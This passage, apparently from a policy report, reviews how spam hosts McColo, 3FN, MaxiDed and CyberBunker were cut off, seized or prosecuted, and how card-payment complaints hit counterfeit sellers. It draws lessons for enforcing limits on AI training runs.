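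Global Crossing would not comment. Benny Ng of Hurricane Electric told Krebs that his company had seen "no compelling overall picture" before it received the *Post*'s findings. According to *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* (Krebs, 2008), Ng added that lists of spam-sending addresses would not have exposed McColo, since the spam came from infected computers elsewhere, and that reading customers' traffic would have broken privacy law. John Bambenek, a security analyst, was unconvinced and compared this to a motel owner acting surprised when police arrest the prostitutes who rent his rooms by the hour. Hurricane Electric may not have understood the whole operation, but Spamhaus had been warning about McColo for several years, and it took a newspaper's attention to make the providers act.

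McColo came back online four days later, on Saturday, November 15, when a reseller of network capacity called Giglinx connected it to the San Jose equipment of Telia, a European carrier. The servers had not moved and still had their old addresses, so infected computers that had been trying to contact them could reach them again and resumed spamming. Telia cut the connection after a few hours, under pressure from security researchers. By then Rustock's operators had probably regained control of 10,000 to 15,000 of its estimated 100,000 computers, according to the security company FireEye.

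In the week after McColo was cut off, FireEye observed more than 450,000 infected machines try and fail to reach its servers, eWeek (2008) reported. The malicious software was still on those machines, and anyone who could restore the old addresses or supply new ones could use it.

### How far spam fell

Reports at the time associated the cut-off with falls in spam of between just over 40 percent and 75 percent. The lowest figure came from IronPort, a mail-security company. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) reported that IronPort had counted an average of 190 billion spam messages a day in October, and that the rate fell 41 percent to 112 billion after the cut-off. IronPort was also the source of the 66 percent fall that Krebs reported for Tuesday evening in *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (2008), so the choice of hours and baseline could evidently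 change one company's figure by 25 percentage points. Google, which filtered mail for tens of thousands of businesses, reported a 70 percent fall in its review of the year's spam, *2008* (2009).

Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008) gives the 75 percent as the share of the world's spam that came from botnets with control servers at McColo, not as a measured fall in spam. If some of those botnets also had control servers elsewhere, part of their spam would have continued.

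Spamhaus heard of an even wider range, from 5 to 90 percent, and attributed it to where people counted. Many mail servers first check the sender's address against a blocklist and refuse the connection if it is listed, so only the remaining messages reach the filters that examine content. Because blocklists already stopped most botnet mail, a company that counted only the messages that got past them saw little change. Spamhaus counted every attempted delivery and found a fall of about 60 percent, which makes its figure a better guide to traffic than the lowest ones. People with good filters may have noticed no change in their inboxes.

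The most detailed measurements come from Clayton (2009), *How much did shutting down McColo help?*. Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, studied seven weeks of mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, from October 6 to November 24, 2008. Spam dropped sharply after the Tuesday of the sixth week, when McColo went offline. Ordinary mail, which would also have fallen if the provider had lost customers or its equipment had failed, stayed fairly steady at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays. Spam also varied much less from day to day after the shutdown. Clayton took the earlier swings as a sign that a small number of very large senders had been responsible.

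The effect was greatest on mail to addresses that did not exist. The provider had rejected 900,000 such messages on some days before the cut-off, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day, a fall of 94 percent from the highest days. However, it used this check for only a few of its customers, so the figure does not represent spam as a whole. Mail from blocklisted senders also fell by more than the total. Clayton concluded that how the shutdown affected people would have depended heavily on which defenses they used, and that headline figures did not fully describe its effect.

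The fall in spam was also widespread, because servers in one San Jose office building had been directing computers nearly everywhere. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) examined a security vendor's data on the reputation of sending addresses and found reductions in 87 percent of the regions that sent spam.

### How soon it came back

Spam volumes began to rise after about two weeks. In the last days of November, the operators of Rustock and Srizbi got their botnets running again. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008), the filtering companies disagreed on how far spam had recovered. IronPort put it at less than half its earlier level, and MessageLabs put it at about two-thirds.

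On December 8 IronPort counted about 94.6 billion messages, according to Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets* (2008). That was half the October average. IronPort called it a partial recovery, but it was lower than the 112 billion the company had reported immediately after the cut-off, so volumes must have kept falling before they began to rise.

By late January 2009, MessageLabs put spam at 80 to 90 percent of its level before the McColo cut-off, according to The Register's *Spam volumes increase to pre-McColo takedown levels* (2009). Google's count had risen 156 percent since November. If Google measured that rise from the low point, after a 70 percent fall, spam was back to about 77 percent of its earlier level, just below MessageLabs's range. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that its weekly average returned to the earlier level in the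 second half of March, a little over four months after the cut-off. By July, volumes were almost three times as high as just before the cut-off, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spam volumes exceeded pre-McColo levels this year*.

Some of the businesses behind the spam did not recover. A year later, Silicon UK quoted Bradley Anstis, a security researcher, as saying that Srizbi had never fully recovered, despite a brief revival in November, whereas Rustock had been disrupted immediately but then rebuilt. New botnets also appeared, including Waledac and Bredo. Google thought that operators might be building sturdier botnets that sent less spam, or holding back existing ones to avoid drawing attention to another host.

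### Pricewert: disconnection by court order

In June 2009 the American government used the courts to disconnect a host. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, sued Pricewert, which ran a hosting service called 3FN from data centers in San Jose. Pricewert was registered in Oregon and owned by two companies in Belize, and the people who answered the complaints it received appeared to be in Ukraine or Estonia.

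Some of the FTC's evidence against 3FN came from McColo. Sean Zadig, a NASA investigator, had traced break-ins at the agency to McColo's servers and copied several of the servers under a search warrant. One held chat logs in which 3FN's head of programming discussed running a customer's botnet of 200,000 computers. The FTC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2009) combined these logs with reports from anti-spam and child-protection groups. Between November 2008 and March 2009, Spamhaus had told 3FN about command-and-control servers at 17 of its addresses. 3FN replied that it had removed them, but at least five were still running. Spam recovered from the McColo cut-off in the same months, so some of McColo's customers may have moved to 3FN, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

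The FTC asked the judge to act without telling Pricewert, arguing that with advance notice the company and its customers would move their material to other providers. The judge agreed on June 2, the day after the date on the FTC's motion. He ordered Pricewert's upstream providers and data centers to disconnect it immediately, without warning, and froze its assets. The order closed the gap that McColo had used, because the data centers also had to keep the machines offline.

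Google's *Q2 2009 spam trends* (2009) reports that spam immediately fell 30 percent when 3FN went down on June 4. By about the end of the month, it had risen 14 percent from the low, which would put it at roughly 80 percent of its earlier level. The next April, in *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), Google wrote that spam had rebounded in less than a month. Unless Google meant a partial recovery, the remaining 20 percent must have returned within days.

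The order worked better against the company. Pricewert never answered the lawsuit, and in 2010 the court permanently barred it from its illegal activities and appointed a receiver to sell its assets (FTC, 2010). The FTC had estimated Pricewert's total revenue at $2.16 million over at least six years, or about $360,000 a year, yet the company had apparently supported nearly a third of the spam that Google was seeing.

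Anita Ramasastry, a law professor, predicted that such suits would at best push cybercrime elsewhere. In *The FTC Goes to Court to Ban a Rogue Web Host* (2009), she noted that an American court could cut connections and freeze money inside the United States but would struggle to make foreign owners bring money back. The quick return of spam is consistent with her prediction, although Google's counts cannot show where 3FN's customers went.

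### What the traffic figures can establish

The evidence that disconnecting McColo caused the drop in spam in November 2008 is strong. Several companies with different customers saw spam fall within hours of the disconnection, while ordinary mail at Clayton's provider held steady. Even better evidence came on November 15, when McColo's connection returned and its botnets resumed spamming without any change to the servers or the infected computers.

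A smaller or slower change, such as a 10 percent fall over a month, would be much harder to interpret, because spam varied so much anyway that nobody could have told from the totals whether a cut-off had worked. Google's highest daily count of 2008, for example, came on April 23 during a wave of misdirected bounce messages and had nothing to do with any host's connection.

How long the effect lasted is less certain, because that depends on how much spam there would have been if McColo had stayed online. According to Google's figures, spam growth had nearly stopped by the autumn of 2008. If volumes would otherwise have stayed flat, the effect lasted about four months. But in the first quarter of 2008 spam had grown by about 1 percent a day, enough to roughly double it in three months. If that growth would have returned in early 2009 without the shutdown, spam in late March was still only about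 half of what it would have been, even though it was back at its November level.

Google also saw that successive disconnections had less and less effect. After another provider, Real Host, went down in 2009, spam recovered in two days.

| Host | Cut off | Immediate fall in spam | Time until spam recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrivo | September 2008 | No figure | 3 days |
| McColo | November 2008 | 41 to 70 percent | About 4 months |
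| 3FN | June 2009 | 30 percent | Under a month |
| Real Host | 2009 | No figure | 2 days |

The last three rows fit Google's description, and botnet operators had good reason to spread out their servers after McColo. Atrivo does not fit, because it was disconnected first and the effect was one of the shortest. The size of the host may explain how long the effect lasted as well as the order of events does. McColo housed the controllers of several of the largest botnets, so its customers had more to rebuild. Four cases are too few to separate the two explanations, especially since the figure for Atrivo comes from IronPort and those for 3FN and Real Host come from Google.

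Total spam is also a poor measure of what happened to any one spammer, because it can return to its old level when new botnets replace dead ones, as they did after Srizbi failed. For a limit on AI training, the fate of a particular operation may matter more than the total, because an agreement could fail if a single forbidden run succeeded. By that standard, McColo's disconnection did better than the spam totals suggest, since it ended the host and helped to ruin one of its biggest customers. But Srizbi was vulnerable because its infected computers needed constant orders over the internet, and a training run on a single site does not need such orders.

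### Who should decide

Nobody gave McColo a hearing, and no authority had charged it with a crime. Techdirt's *Do We Really Want An Internet Run By Lynch Mobs?* objected that providers who act on their own may choose the wrong target or cut off innocent users, who then have little recourse. It added that criminals who lose an American host can move to countries with weaker cybercrime laws. Earl Zmijewski, who wrote the Renesys analysis of Atrivo, wondered why the police had not acted first. Maxim Weinstein, who managed an anti-malware group, applauded the researchers but asked what had happened to McColo's legitimate customers, according to Computerworld's *McColo takedown*.

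Ferguson, who had contributed to a report on McColo, replied in the comments under Techdirt's article that the providers had a contractual right to drop a customer that broke their terms. He said researchers had documented the crimes for more than two years and given the evidence to law enforcement, which had not intervened. He called the case an exception. Jart Armin, another researcher, quoted an FBI spokesman as saying that the bureau's business had to be prosecution, not prevention. But a federal official told Krebs that investigators were struggling to build a case against McColo that would convince a jury.

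The contractual argument establishes that the providers acted legally, which Techdirt's writer had not disputed. But providers' terms are often broad enough to let them also cut off a lawful customer that someone powerful dislikes. In October 2009 the US Chamber of Commerce sent the carrier Hurricane Electric a letter about a website that parodied the Chamber. Hurricane Electric shut down the parody, along with hundreds of unrelated sites that used the same smaller host. On the operators' list, Jeff (2009) responded that he would never buy transit from a company that censored anything except child pornography without a court order.

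The court order against Pricewert also hurt innocent customers. It took down more than 15,000 websites, according to Ramasastry, and within two weeks more than 20 customers had written to the judge to ask for their data. One said he was losing thousands of dollars a day. Unlike McColo's customers, they could ask a court for help. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (2009) put an outside firm in charge of the servers and required it to return lawful data. The firm received 59 claims, and by January 2010 all but three of the claimants had their data back, according to the same court's *Order on Motions for Default Judgment and for Appointment of Liquidating Receiver* (2010). Two customers wanted to sue the FTC and its lawyers for unlawful seizure and for taking property without compensation. The judge would not let them join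 the case but allowed them to advise him on its effects.

Ferguson was probably right that in 2008 the realistic alternative to voluntary action was no action, but the Pricewert case weakens that defense for later cut-offs. The FTC needed only a civil case, which has a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial. Once it had its evidence, it got its order about as quickly as Krebs had got results from Hurricane Electric. Such an order is also harder to escape by switching upstream providers, as Atrivo did, because an American provider that knowingly took on the banned host would risk trouble with the court. The host would probably have had to move its servers abroad to find another provider.

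## What seized servers revealed about later bulletproof hosts

McColo ran its own network, which made it easy to identify. Researchers could count the complaints against each autonomous system, and one with far more than its share was probably a bulletproof host. By 2009 software could do this automatically. Other companies could then block every address the host owned, and upstream providers had a reason to refuse its traffic. Many hosts responded by giving up their networks and renting servers on other companies' networks.

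### Hiding among ordinary customers

Reseller hosting resembles subletting. A legitimate hosting company rents servers in bulk, at a discount, to small firms that find their own customers and often handle complaints about them. A bulletproof host that joins such a program gets a small block of the company's addresses. Few people block the whole network to stop the abuse, because that would also block the company's lawful customers. When complaints pile up, the host moves its own customers to another block or another company.

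*Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) measured how common this had become. The researchers took about 30,000 addresses that a commercial blacklist had flagged over three days in July 2016 and looked up the network behind each one. Only 50 of them, or 0.17 percent, belonged to networks with a bad enough reputation to count as bulletproof. Blocking those networks would by then have stopped almost none of the abuse. The figure does not measure how much abuse came from resellers, because some of the other addresses may have belonged to innocent customers whose machines criminals had hacked.

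The researchers also tested how hard it was to become a reseller. They applied to two hosting companies, ColoCrossing and Voxility, using a false name and address and a working phone number. Within days they had a server in the United States for $79 a month and one in Europe for $215. One company checked the phone number by text message, and the other called, mostly to make a sales pitch.

To find malicious resellers, the researchers trained a program on 14 features of each address block, such as how quickly websites came and went. It flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 autonomous systems. On labeled examples, it caught 98 percent of the malicious blocks, and only 1.5 percent of its alarms were false. But when the researchers bought service from bulletproof hosts, the program flagged only a third of the 21 blocks their service came from. The program took 130 days on average to detect blocks that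 were not already suspicious at the start, while the blocks that providers withdrew from customers had lasted about 120 days. It also depended on hosting companies to record in a public registry which customer held which block.

### The MaxiDed database

MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica, usually left no such record because it had no autonomous system or IP addresses of its own. It started as a small, apparently ordinary host, and in 2011 it began openly selling servers for abuse. By May 2018 it was advertising 2,921 server packages that allowed some kind of abuse, compared with between 3 and 55 at each of five rivals that Alrwais and colleagues had studied.

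That month Dutch and Thai police seized MaxiDed's servers and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. Dutch investigators restored the company's administrative database and gave researchers access. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019), which analyzes that database, is the first study of a bulletproof host based on the host's own records. Two of its authors worked for the Dutch police's high-tech crime unit. The records ran from January 2011 to May 2018 and covered 56,113 server packages, 66,886 orders, about 31,000 customer payments and 26,562 support tickets.

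Criminals have reasons to falsify their records, so the researchers compared the database with outside evidence. The police had wiretapped the administrative server for more than two years, and their intercepts, the best check available, agreed with the seized data. Every package on archived copies of MaxiDed's website from 2015 to 2018 also appeared in the database. For more than 50 packages on sale in April 2018, the recorded cost matched the price on the supplier's own website.

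The evidence on what MaxiDed earned is weaker than the evidence on what it sold. Police had obtained ten days of transactions for one account at WebMoney, an online payment service, and the researchers could match only 17 of the 31 WebMoney payments that MaxiDed had logged for those days. They counted this as support for the data but did not explain the other 14. The early records also have gaps, including one of 135 days in the payments for 2011.

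### How the money moved

MaxiDed was a marketplace, though its customers did not know it. A customer who wanted a server for a counterfeit pharmacy, for example, would pay money into a MaxiDed account in advance and pick a server from the website, where each listing stated which kinds of abuse it allowed. The median price for a whole machine of this sort was $146 a month. MaxiDed kept 20 percent, or about $29, and passed the other $117 to the outside merchant who had listed the server. The merchant rented the machine from a legitimate hosting company, which might know nothing about MaxiDed, and kept whatever was left. Many merchants copied their listings from hosting companies' auction pages.

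Customers carried most of the risk of early shutdowns. MaxiDed gave no refund if the hosting company shut a server down early, and in one support ticket its staff demanded a $300 "abuse fee" to switch a suspended server back on. Customers coped by renting for short periods. The median lease was about three months for low-risk uses such as file sharing, and one month for the riskiest packages, which let customers forge the source address of their traffic, usually to flood a target with data. Hosting companies ended 19 percent of those riskiest leases early, and the median loss was six days of service. In every category, most servers ran to the end of the lease, so abusive customers often didn't need protection from takedowns.

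This made the service cheap. Noroozian and colleagues found that the median virtual server, which is a share of a machine, cost $35 a month when sold for abuse, 40 percent more than the $25 for an ordinary one. The median for a whole machine was $146, 54 percent more than the ordinary $95. These medians come from two different groups of MaxiDed's own listings, so some of the difference may reflect better hardware. The riskiest packages cost about 3.5 times as much as ordinary ones.

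Supply was plentiful. The merchants had used 394 hosting companies, and customers only ever bought about a fifth of the packages that allowed abuse. The researchers looked up 220 of the servers in the public registry that the 2017 detection program relied on. In 76 percent of cases the registry did not show that the hosting company had passed the addresses on to anyone, and none of the entries pointed to MaxiDed.

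### Thin profits

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million in a little over seven years, including its sales of ordinary servers. After payments to merchants and suppliers, it had $280,618 left, from which it had to pay for staff, offices and equipment. Its owners made far more money from DepFile, a file-sharing service they ran on servers rented through MaxiDed. DepFile was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. It never paid its bills, and by the end it owed MaxiDed about $400,000.

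| Year | MaxiDed revenue | MaxiDed profit before overheads | DepFile profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $80,000 | $79,000 | No figure |
| 2012 | $345,000 | $273,000 | No figure |
| 2013 | $458,000 | $278,000 | $86,000 |
| 2014 | $420,000 | $91,000 | $934,000 |
| 2015 | $615,000 | $44,000 | $809,000 |
| 2016 | $733,000 | $7,000 | $965,000 |
| 2017 | $566,000 | −$306,000 | $1,157,000 |
| 2018, to May | $178,000 | −$185,000 | $417,000 |

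The profits for 2011 and 2012 look too high, probably because some payments are missing from the database. A company that resells other people's servers should spend most of its revenue on them, yet the database records costs of only $1,312 for 2011. Without those two years, MaxiDed lost about $71,000 overall, even before overheads. DepFile's unpaid bills account for much of this, but they cannot explain all of the $491,000 lost in 2017 and 2018.

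### Where MaxiDed could be squeezed

Noroozian and colleagues found few good points at which someone might have disrupted MaxiDed's business. Fifteen hosting companies had supplied half of the servers sold for abuse, but none of them seems to have offered anything essential, since the two biggest merchants had only five of the 15 in common and hundreds of other companies were available. Blacklists had little effect. In 2017, no list the researchers checked had flagged more than 40 of the 906 addresses where MaxiDed's customers had websites.

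The merchants were a better target, because two of the 14 offered 89 percent of the packages that allowed abuse. Removing those two would have crippled the marketplace, at least for a while. However, outsiders could not see that the merchants existed, and investigators probably needed the seized database to find them. By then police had closed the marketplace, and the merchants were free to sell through another one.

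Payments had been a weak point too. MaxiDed restricted PayPal to certain customers and dropped it in early 2018. It also added bitcoin and then other cryptocurrencies, which complicates the wider evidence on cutting off payments. By the end, bitcoin had brought in $1.3 million, nearly as much as WebMoney. But MaxiDed still paid its merchants only through WebMoney and one other payment service. Pressure on those two services might have worked even after customers switched to bitcoin, unless the merchants had agreed to take bitcoin too.

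The remaining options were to close the platform or raise its costs. The researchers thought even a small increase in costs might make the business unsustainable. By their figures, a 9 percent rise in what MaxiDed paid merchants and suppliers would have wiped out its recorded profit. MaxiDed had advertised on the open web, and the researchers suggested that a credible threat of prosecution could raise such companies' costs by forcing them to operate more secretly.

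The table gives a reason to doubt this. MaxiDed lost money in 2017 and stayed open, while its owners made more than $1.1 million from DepFile. Noroozian and colleagues speculate that MaxiDed was worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers than as a business. If so, higher costs would have closed it only once they also threatened DepFile's profits. An independent host with the same margins would have been more vulnerable to higher costs.

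### How far one firm's books generalize

Other evidence suggests that MaxiDed's way of getting servers was common. Intel 471, a security company, says cybercriminals now usually choose disposable virtual servers on legitimate cloud networks. It also traced part of a service run by another bulletproof host, Yalishanda, which hid among large cloud providers such as Alibaba and Google Cloud from 2018 to 2020. Neither finding shows whether other hosts split the work between a platform and outside merchants, as MaxiDed did.

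MaxiDed's prices and profits are harder to generalize. When Alrwais and colleagues shopped for servers, virtual servers for running botnets cost $250 a month on average, about seven times MaxiDed's median price for a virtual server that allowed abuse. One host quoted $650 for a whole machine with protection against Spamhaus's blocklists. These sellers may have offered real resistance to takedowns, whereas MaxiDed mostly just allowed abuse. Hosts that charge that much could have high profit margins, but no financial records comparable to MaxiDed's exist to confirm it.

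Thin margins are also a poor guide to what an AI developer could afford. MaxiDed's merchants competed to sell cheap, interchangeable machines to customers who expected to lose some of them. A developer planning a forbidden training run would be buying scarce chips and might value the result at billions of dollars. It could pay a host many times the normal price, so making evasion somewhat more expensive would be unlikely to stop it. Cutting off the supply of chips would be more promising.

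### CyberBunker

CyberBunker kept all of its machines in a bunker, while MaxiDed's merchants spread their servers over hundreds of companies. It started around 2000 in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands. After a fire there, investigators found an ecstasy laboratory, and CyberBunker's Dutch founder looked for a similar place in Germany. In June 2013 a foundation he chaired bought a 13-hectare former military site in Traben-Trarbach, in western Germany, whose bunker had five underground floors and more than 300 rooms.

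The fullest account of CyberBunker's business is a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2023). CyberBunker promised to host anything except child pornography and terrorism and to keep customers online "no matter what". Customers ordered by e-mail without giving a name and paid more than 90 percent of the rent in bitcoin. CyberBunker implied on its website that the servers were still in the Netherlands, and most of the addresses were in the name of a Dutch shell company. Staff left about 80 percent of abuse reports unread. When the police asked about one drug market, the founder destroyed the hard disk that held the market's data.

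Even so, CyberBunker depended on its upstream providers. The judgment describes a few cases in which staff switched off a customer's server after repeated complaints. They did so only because they feared that the upstream provider would block their addresses or disconnect the whole bunker, which its thick walls and armored doors could not prevent.

No upstream provider seems to have disconnected CyberBunker. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) identified three blocks of the host's addresses and checked routing tables archived every eight hours from June 2013 until the police raid in September 2019. Each block kept the same upstream providers throughout. Some detection systems look for frequent changes of provider, like Atrivo's, and would have missed CyberBunker.

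The same researchers found 1,159 domain names that had pointed to the bunker between 2016 and 2019, nearly 70 percent of them to 18 IP addresses. They recovered old copies of 468 of the sites. The largest group was 152 blogs filled with machine-generated text to attract visitors, and only 33 sites were classified under drugs. These counts understate the crime in the bunker, because markets on Tor do not need ordinary domain names.

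The traffic revealed more. Kopp and colleagues examined six weeks of traffic samples from the summer of 2019, taken from a Tier 1 network and a large internet exchange, where networks trade traffic. Machines in the bunker had scanned for vulnerable equipment in more than 88,000 blocks of 256 addresses each. They also sent unusually many web packets of 200 to 300 bytes, which would be consistent with short commands to hijacked computers, though the researchers could not read the contents. At two other large hosts, most web packets were either much smaller or much larger.

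The volume of traffic was modest. The paper gives an average of 4.5 megabits per second, but its total of 18.9 terabytes over six weeks works out at about 42, so the authors may have confused bits with bytes. Both figures come from samples, and the bunker's full traffic could have been greater. An observer looking only for heavy traffic might have missed the bunker. A single-site training run could also have little outside traffic, and its operators would have no reason to scan strangers' networks or send orders to a botnet.

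### The raid and the trial

About 600 police officers took part in the raid on CyberBunker's bunker in Traben-Trarbach on September 26, 2019. CyberBunker had operated there for about six years, and police had known of crimes on its servers for much of that time. In October 2014, Dutch investigators had acted against a cannabis market that it hosted.

In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organization. CyberBunker's founder was sentenced to five years and nine months in prison, six others to terms ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months, and the eighth to a suspended term of one year. SecurityWeek's *Germany Jails Operators of ‘Cyberbunker’ Darknet Hub* reports that CyberBunker's customers included Wall Street Market, an online marketplace that dealt mostly in drugs. The court counted 239,617 drug offenses on the marketplace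 while CyberBunker hosted it, with total sales of about €41 million.

But the court acquitted all eight of aiding any of their customers' crimes. Under German law, a helper must know the essential features of the crime. Prosecutors could not link particular defendants to particular servers for some customers, and for others they could not prove that the defendants knew what was on a server when they helped run it. CyberBunker's policy of not asking therefore helped protect the defendants from the aiding charges. It did not protect them from the charge of belonging to a criminal organization, because the business existed to shield crime in general.

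In September 2023 the BGH upheld the convictions and the acquittals. Hosts are not normally liable for customers' content they do not know about, but the court ruled that this legal protection does not cover a business designed to shelter crime. It also ordered the Trier court to reconsider whether to confiscate a long list of seized equipment.

The federal judges rejected the Trier court's widely quoted finding that 83.86 percent of CyberBunker's customers had used it for crime. The Trier court had counted the servers with criminal content on the day of the raid and treated their share as the share of criminal customers over six years. But some customers rented several servers, and some servers held several customers' sites. The judges still accepted that the great majority of the rented space had been used for crime.

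Investigators opened 227 follow-up cases against customers of the German "cyber bunker" but had to drop most of them because they could not identify the people involved. Senior prosecutor Jörg Angerer gave this account in an Austrian newspaper report, which Dissent (2021) reposted in *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany*.

A data-center owner who rented chips for a forbidden training run could try the same defense, that he never asked what the customer was computing. The criminal-organization charge might not fit an owner with one bad customer among many good ones. A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring anyone who rents out a large cluster to find out what the customer will use it for, and by punishing failure to ask.

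### One bunker or hundreds of suppliers

CyberBunker lost its servers, staff and building in a single raid. Seven years later, in September 2026, the bunker was still unsold despite interest from 54 potential buyers, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Warum der Cyberbunker noch immer nicht verkauft ist* (2026). The seizure of MaxiDed closed the marketplace, but the merchants probably kept their supplier accounts and their knowledge of which hosting companies asked few questions. Noroozian and colleagues expected them to move to other marketplaces, but the database ends with the seizure, so it cannot show whether they did.

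Disposable servers suited MaxiDed's customers because each server did a small job that another could take over. At its peak, the company had only 1,620 active servers across all its customers. The chips in a conventional training run have to work together, so a developer could not scatter them over 394 hosting companies unless methods for splitting AI training among sites became good enough. Until then, the chips would sit in one place, much like CyberBunker's servers, and a single raid could seize them all.

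CyberBunker ran for another six years before that raid, and the police monitored MaxiDed's server for more than two years before they seized it. Both businesses did harm gradually, so investigators could let them run while collecting evidence for a trial. A large cluster could break some of the proposed training limits within a month. If inspectors had to build a criminal case first, they would arrive long after the model was finished and copied. They would need the power to enter a site, or have it shut down, on much less evidence than the court in Trier required.

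## Studies of cutting off payments

MaxiDed's customers could replace a lost server cheaply, and no upstream provider seems to have disconnected CyberBunker. But both hosts, and most of the criminals who rented from them, had to collect money. Someone who wants to stop such a business can target its bank accounts instead of its servers. The most careful studies of this approach examined online shops that used spam to sell counterfeit drugs, watches and software.

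### How a card payment works

When a customer orders $100 of counterfeit Viagra from one of these shops, the shop sends the card number and price to its acquiring bank. That bank sends a request over the Visa or Mastercard network to the bank that issued the card, which approves the payment and sets the money aside. About a day later, the issuing bank transfers the money to the acquiring bank, which credits the shop.

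If a customer's pills never arrive, she can dispute the charge months later, and the acquiring bank must cover the refund if the shop has disappeared. Many banks therefore refuse to serve online pharmacies, and the others charge them high fees. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), an ordinary shop might pay less than 2 percent of each sale in fees, while a middleman serving high-risk sellers might take 10 percent or more. Such middlemen commonly held back another 10 percent for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. On a $100 sale, the shop might receive $80 at first and $10 later. It typically owed $40 to the spammer who had referred the customer.

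A shop that lost its account could also lose the money held back, which in many cases exceeded $1 million. Then it had to find another bank. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) compares this with replacing other things a spammer needs. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar, and a virtual server from a bulletproof host as little as $30 a month. Opening a merchant account took days or weeks because the bank, the card network and a payment processor all had to agree. Some middlemen let sellers use existing accounts, but the researchers could not find one who would set this up in less than five days.

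### Following spam to the bank

Levchenko and his colleagues studied which suppliers spammers shared. Between August and October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion spam links, some from security companies and some from botnet software they ran under observation. Their software visited the advertised sites and grouped similar pages together. They found that 45 organizations, called affiliate programs, were behind the shops selling drugs, replicas and software. An affiliate program supplied the website, goods and payment handling, and paid independent spammers a commission to bring in buyers.

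The researchers then tried to place 120 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. The card issuers approved 76 of the payments, and 56 were completed. The company that supplied the cards showed the researchers its transaction records, which identified the acquiring bank for each sale.

The 76 approved payments went through only 13 banks. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the programs behind more than 95 percent of the spam. The Azerbaijani bank, Azerigazbank, alone accounted for over 60 percent.

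These percentages measure spam rather than sales, so a program that sent little spam but sold a lot would barely affect them. The researchers also could not buy from all 69,000 domains, so they assumed that every site in a program used the same bank. Their purchases supported this assumption, with two exceptions. When they kept ordering for another four months, they found that many programs had changed banks, but nearly always to another bank on the original list, and only one new bank appeared.

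Banks made a better chokepoint than domain registrars because they were both few and slow to replace. Domain sales were also concentrated, with one Russian registrar, NauNet, selling almost 40 percent of the domains advertised in the spam. But hundreds of other registrars were available, and Levchenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which spammers quickly got around registrars that acted against them.

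The researchers proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain online payments to the acquiring banks that served spammers. Investigators could make a few test purchases to find out which bank a program had moved to, then add that bank to a blocklist before the program could move again. This would not require help from Azerbaijan or Latvia, where selling the goods might be legal. The researchers expected political resistance but pointed out that American card issuers already refused some gambling payments.

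### What complaints did to sellers

The card networks and the owners of counterfeited brands pressured the acquiring banks. A brand owner would buy a fake version of its product and send the evidence to Visa or Mastercard. The network would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to fix the problem or face fines. Visa had tightened its rules in June 2011, naming online pharmacies as high-risk and requiring banks that signed new contracts with high-risk online sellers to have at least $100 million in capital.

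McCoy and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on *Click Trajectories*, were already making regular purchases when the complaints began. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy and 15 software programs, and 429 went through. They also obtained the dates and targets of about 170 complaints from late 2011 onward. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

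For example, a pharmacy program called PharmCash had one account in Mauritius and one in Georgia in November 2011. Both disappeared within two months of a complaint, and PharmCash opened a new account at each bank. After another round of complaints, those disappeared too, and PharmCash moved to two banks in China.

Sellers also lose accounts for other reasons, such as too many refunds. To separate the effect of complaints, the researchers looked at their next attempt to buy from a program after one of its accounts went out of use.

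| Lost account | Number | Next sale through the same bank | Next sale through a different bank | No further successful sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacy, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced programs to change banks. But pharmacies that received complaints were no more likely to stop selling than those that lost accounts for other reasons. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, although this is based on only six of 16 accounts. The table may also understate the damage because it counts each account separately, so a program that changed banks three times before closing would count as three survivals and one failure.

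Other evidence suggests that the campaign against software sellers worked much better than the table indicates. One large software manufacturer had pursued every program and complained about each new account as it appeared. In late November 2011, a program called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all such programs had closed, but two had stayed open by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other manufacturers' products. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of that brand, and the other owners had not joined the campaign.

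The pharmacies faced less systematic pressure and had more money to resist it, but they suffered too. One spammer wrote in March 2012 that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

### How sellers adapted

Investigators could identify a seller's bank only by buying something, so sellers tried to block their purchases. Fourteen pharmacy programs called new customers to check their orders. Others demanded a scan of a driver's license or a prescription, or refused cards from banks that investigators had used before. Some served only existing customers. These measures also drove away real buyers. After one program began asking for photo identification, a spammer working for it complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through.

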